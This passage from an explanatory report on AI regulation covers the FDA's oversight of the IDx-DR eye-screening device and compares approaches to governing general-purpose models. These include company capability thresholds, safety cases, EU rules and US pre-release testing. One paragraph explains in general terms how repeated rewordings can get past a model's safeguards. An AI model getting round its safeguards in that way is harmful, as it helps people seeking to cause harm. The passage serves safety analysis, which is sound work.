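The FDA also required a training programme for the staff who take the pictures.

The agency did not assign a value to each error, but it compared their consequences. A false alarm leads to an eye examination that the patient should have every year anyway. A missed case delays treatment, but retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later test may find it. If misses in successive years were independent, a device that misses 13% of cases would miss the same patient two years in a row less than 2% of the time. They are probably not independent, because whatever caused the first miss may still be present a year later.

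### What happened after authorisation

#### Accuracy in other clinics

In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested the device on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital, and only 63% got a result. Staff could not photograph some patients' eyes, and the software rejected other patients' images. But the staff did not use eye drops to widen the pupils or retake rejected pictures, and they sometimes used a different camera. In the American trial, nearly a quarter of patients needed the drops. The German study therefore provides little evidence of how the device performs within its US limits, but it shows what can happen when a clinic works outside them.

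One study shows how much results can depend on which patients are tested. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* (Riotto, Gasser and colleagues, 2024) compared the software with two specialists on 1,141 low-risk patients in Lausanne. The specialists agreed with the software on all 795 patients it cleared. The software graded another 102 as having moderate or severe disease, but the specialists confirmed more than mild disease in only four of them.

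The software's specificity was roughly 91% in both Lausanne and the American trial. But 73% of the patients it flagged in the trial were ill, compared with 4% in Lausanne, because nearly a quarter of the trial's patients had more than mild disease and almost nobody in the Lausanne group did. The software missed no cases in Lausanne, but there were only four, so this is weak evidence about how well it detects serious disease. A device that missed half of such cases would still have a 6% chance of catching all four.

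The definition of the disease also affects the score. On the same Dutch images, the device had a sensitivity of 91% under one grading standard and 68% under another, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*. A regulator therefore has to specify the grading standard along with the percentage.

#### Use and access

The main benefit the FDA expected was that more people would be tested, so usage matters as well as accuracy. Shah, Sokol and colleagues (2024) found in *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in the US* that clinics rarely used such software. It accounted for 0.09% of eye exams in a database covering nearly 5 million people with diabetes, according to *Doctors rarely use AI assisted screening to detect diabetic retinopathy*. The maker of IDx-DR, now called Digital Diagnostics, has since reported that more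 than 1,000 clinics have the device. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the company, rather than the clinician, accepts contractual liability for the diagnosis.

AI screening may help patients get treatment. People who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend a specialist appointment, according to LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) reports that African American patients were more likely to receive a referral if an AI tool screened them. Referrals and appointments are steps towards treatment, but neither result measures how many people kept their sight.

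### Software changes agreed in advance

IDx-DR has changed several times since its authorisation, and the amount of new evidence has varied with the change. In 2021 the FDA cleared a version with a revised user interface after software checks and a usability study, without new clinical data (Innolitics' *K203629*). For version 2.3, in 2022, the company ran the new software on images from the original trial and measured a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1% (Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*).

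Reusing old images is inexpensive and makes two versions easy to compare. But if a company tests several versions on the same images, it may gradually fit the software to them, and the score will rise even though the software works no better in clinics.

A handheld successor, LumineticsGo, uses a cheaper camera that takes one image of each eye instead of two. The company tested it on new patients at eight practices in 2023, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. The researchers publicly registered their goals on 29 March, 26 days after they started enrolling patients. Registering the goals before enrollment began would have been better evidence that nobody had adjusted them.

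A company can now also agree changes with the FDA in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the three parts of such a plan:

- the changes the company intends to make
- the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them
- an assessment of their effects, including any new risks

The FDA reviews the plan with the original application, and the company can then make the listed changes without applying again. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). For example, a plan might let a company retrain its software on more images if the new version passes a fixed test, but not let the software start diagnosing glaucoma.

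This approach could help with driverless taxis, because companies in California can replace the driving software without a new approval. Under a plan agreed in advance, companies could release routine updates after stated tests and send larger changes to the DMV. Such a plan would have caught Waymo's school bus fault only if the tests for every update had included stopped school buses.

### How the alternative sets the bar

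IDx-DR's trial compared the software with fixed goals and did not test eye doctors on the same patients. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard. Many people with diabetes also miss yearly eye exams. When the FDA authorised the device, FDA official Malvina Eydelman said that about half did not see an eye doctor every year (Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*). *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* reports that only 30–40% do so in some smaller health systems and low-income city populations.

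An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a missed case does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. If *s* is the sensitivity and *t* the specificity, a test that everyone takes has a cost of

*C* = 50 × 100 × (1 − *s*) + 900 × (1 − *t*)

An AI tool has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90%. Specialists score 95% on both, but they may not have time to see everyone.

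| Who examines the patients | Missed cases | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool examines everyone | 13 | 90 | 740 |
| Specialists examine everyone | 5 | 45 | 295 |
| Specialists examine half, and nobody examines the rest | 52.5 | 22.5 | About 2,648 |
| Specialists examine half, and the tool examines the rest | 9 | 67.5 | About 518 |

If specialists can see every patient, replacing them with the tool more than doubles the cost. If they can see only half, using the tool for everyone cuts the cost by 72%. Specialists would have to see about 91% of patients to match the tool.

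The minimum acceptable sensitivity changes just as much. With its specificity fixed at 90%, the tool needs a sensitivity of about 96% to match specialists who see everyone, but only 49% to match specialists who see half. So the minimum viable quality for the same task can depend heavily on what patients would otherwise get.

Changing the weight given to a missed case has less effect. The tool beats specialists who reach half the patients as long as a miss is at least 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and it loses to specialists who see everyone, whatever the weight. The specialists' accuracy matters more. If their sensitivity were 73%, the best of the three earlier results, the weighted total for seeing everyone would be 1,395 and the tool would do better.

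When specialists are scarce, the cheapest option is for them to keep seeing the half of patients they already see and to offer the tool to the rest. If everyone switches to the tool, the total cost falls, but the patients who lose their specialist are worse off. A regulator could therefore authorise the tool only for clinics without an eye specialist.

The calculation assumes that flagged patients get treatment, which may not happen if the nearest specialist has a six-month waiting list. It also assumes that everyone who takes the test gets a result. If only 63% did, as in the German hospital, and nobody examined the others, the tool's cost would rise to about 2,300, erasing most of its advantage over specialists who see half the patients.

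### Medical devices built on general-purpose models

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. A device maker can build a medical product on one without having trained it. By August 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but most did not use generative AI, which produces text, images or audio (MedTech Dive). No device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, according to another MedTech Dive report.

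On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how it might regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The FDA considered ranking a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026)). A program that drafts a note for a doctor to check would rank lower on independence than one that orders a drug.

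The paper also raises the idea of assessing these devices by competency, much as medical authorities assess doctors, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Doctors take exams on a sample of medicine and then treat conditions the exams didn't cover. This works partly because a person who can handle difficult cases can usually handle easy ones. AI models are less consistent. A model may pass a specialist exam and still misread a simple dose, so a regulator would need to test more of its tasks directly.

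The developer of the underlying model could give the FDA a file about it, so that each device maker would not have to obtain the same information. The file would not authorise any medical use, and each maker would still have to prove that its own device was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials (2026)). This keeps the judgement tied to a stated use. But RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* lists difficulties described in the paper itself, such as unclear limits on a device's intended use and how little device makers can see of models that other companies supply.

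None of this is policy yet; the paper is neither draft nor final guidance (Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach*). It drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice (RAPS's *GenAI*). AI guidance is among the FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

### Where the method breaks down

The method is hard to apply from the start to a general-purpose model released to the public. The company cannot list everything people will use the model for, so it has no equivalent of an operational design domain. A test that covers law, medicine and programming may miss a task that becomes common a month later.

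There is also no single human benchmark for a model. A person without a lawyer may have no alternative to a chatbot's legal advice, while a law firm has trained lawyers. Someone trying to make a weapon could otherwise learn from textbooks, websites and other companies' models. The same model can be better than the alternative for the person without a lawyer and worse for the law firm, while adding to the danger from the person making a weapon.

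Users who seek harm create a further problem, because an average error rate is a poor guide to what a determined person can obtain. Suppose a model's safeguards fail at random on one dangerous request in 10,000. Someone who tries 10,000 different wordings has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and can then share the wording that worked. This is less of a problem for driverless taxis, because pedestrians do not normally search for a way of crossing the road that a taxi will fail to detect.

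### What companies and governments use instead

#### Capability thresholds

Several AI companies have set limits on how good a model can become at something dangerous before it needs stronger protection. These limits work in the opposite direction from the bar for driverless taxis, which requires a company to show that its taxis drive well enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes, and needs safeguards during development as well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* works similarly. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model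 had reached its threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction.

These thresholds meet the requirement to set a criterion before testing, and Anthropic's decision counted doubt about safety against the product. However, a company that writes its own thresholds can change them. Under its framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This is partly reasonable, because a second dangerous model may add little to the harm the first makes possible. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

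Thresholds also cover only a few severe dangers. A model could stay below all of them and still give bad medical advice to millions of people.

#### Safety cases for models

Other researchers want AI developers to make the same kind of structured argument that taxi companies make. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several such arguments. The simplest is that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, which a developer would support by giving the model dangerous tasks and showing that it fails. That evidence can become outdated, because someone may later get better results from the same model with new tools or further training.

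When a model is capable enough to be dangerous, the argument that it is safe has to rest on its safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could work. Testers try to defeat the safeguards and record how much effort it takes. The developer combines the results with estimates of how many people would attempt misuse and how soon they would give up to calculate the remaining risk. After release, the developer keeps testing and responds if the safeguards become easier to defeat.

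This restores several of the seven steps for one kind of harm. The numbers about attackers are the weakest because, while a taxi company can count how often pedestrians step into the road, nobody has a reliable count of people who would build a biological weapon if a chatbot helped them.

#### The European Union's two sets of rules

The EU's AI Act uses both approaches. For most systems, the rules depend on the "intended purpose", the use that the provider specifies, including its context and conditions. A provider of a system for a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants, must manage the risks of that purpose and declare how accurate the system is. A substantial change requires a new assessment, but under a provision similar to the FDA's rule, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial.

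General-purpose models have separate rules because they have no single purpose. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since a smaller model trained by better methods may be more capable than a larger one.

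Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, these developers should define in advance which systemic risks they will accept and explain why. Like the EU's vehicle rules, the code lets developers choose the criteria.

Under the Act, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties for the new use. It may struggle to fulfil them if the original developer reveals little about the model.

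#### Testing before release in the United States

In June 2026 a US executive order set out a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order says it creates no licence requirement. In the same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

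Government testers may know about threats that a company does not, and examining a model before release avoids having to recall it. But in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the arrangement, according to The Information. Without a published criterion, outsiders cannot tell whether the government blocks models because they are dangerous or for some other reason. California's "unreasonable risk" standard is also vague, but the DMV at least publishes the list of evidence that a taxi company must supply.

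| Approach | What triggers the requirements | Who sets the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Company thresholds | A dangerous capability | The company |
| Proposed safety cases | A planned release or use | The developer, or a regulator if the law requires one |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | The intended purpose | The law in general terms, with details from the provider and technical standards |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | General abilities, with extra duties for systemic risk | The law, with acceptance criteria from the developer |
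| US testing in 2026 | A planned release of a leading model | The government, without a published criterion |

### Can limits on deployment restore a bounded use?

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf proposes giving general-purpose models operational design domains like those of automated vehicles. On this view, no one can usefully judge whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

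A hospital could apply this method by putting a model inside a program that summarises discharge letters and refuses other tasks. Named staff would log in, and a doctor would check each summary. The hospital could compare the summaries with those that doctors write, count omitted drugs separately from clumsy sentences, and start with one ward. If the program did badly on letters about children, the hospital could exclude those letters, as California took Waymo off the freeways while leaving its other services running.

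The limits don't have to be perfect, but a filter that is adequate in one setting can be useless in another. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of requests outside the permitted task. If hospital staff make 50 such requests a year, one gets through every two years on average. If a public service receives a million a year, 10,000 get through, some of them from people trying to cause harm.

The opposing view is that the danger lies in the model's abilities and is therefore present wherever the model is used. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) give three reasons in *Frontier AI Regulation* why controlling particular uses may not be enough. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release. Developers have trouble preventing a released model from causing harm. Abilities can also spread quickly, for example when a company publishes a model or someone steals it.

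The method most clearly fails when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, remove its safeguards and ignore the developer's stated purpose. Unlike a taxi company, which can recall its cars, the developer cannot recall every copy. Safe use in a thousand hospitals would provide no evidence about what a criminal could do with another copy.

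The disagreement therefore depends largely on who controls access. Limits can confine a model to a defined set of uses again when one organisation runs it, knows who is using it, can see failures and can switch it off. They cannot do this for published weights, and they only partly work for a chatbot that anyone can sign up for under a false name.

A government could assess the model and each important use separately, as Germany does when it approves a driverless vehicle and its operating area. Assessors would examine what harm the model could do if its safeguards failed or someone copied it. A hospital using the model to write discharge summaries would still have to show that they were good enough for its patients. Neither assessment could replace the other, because a model that cannot help anyone build a weapon may still leave a penicillin allergy out of a discharge summary.
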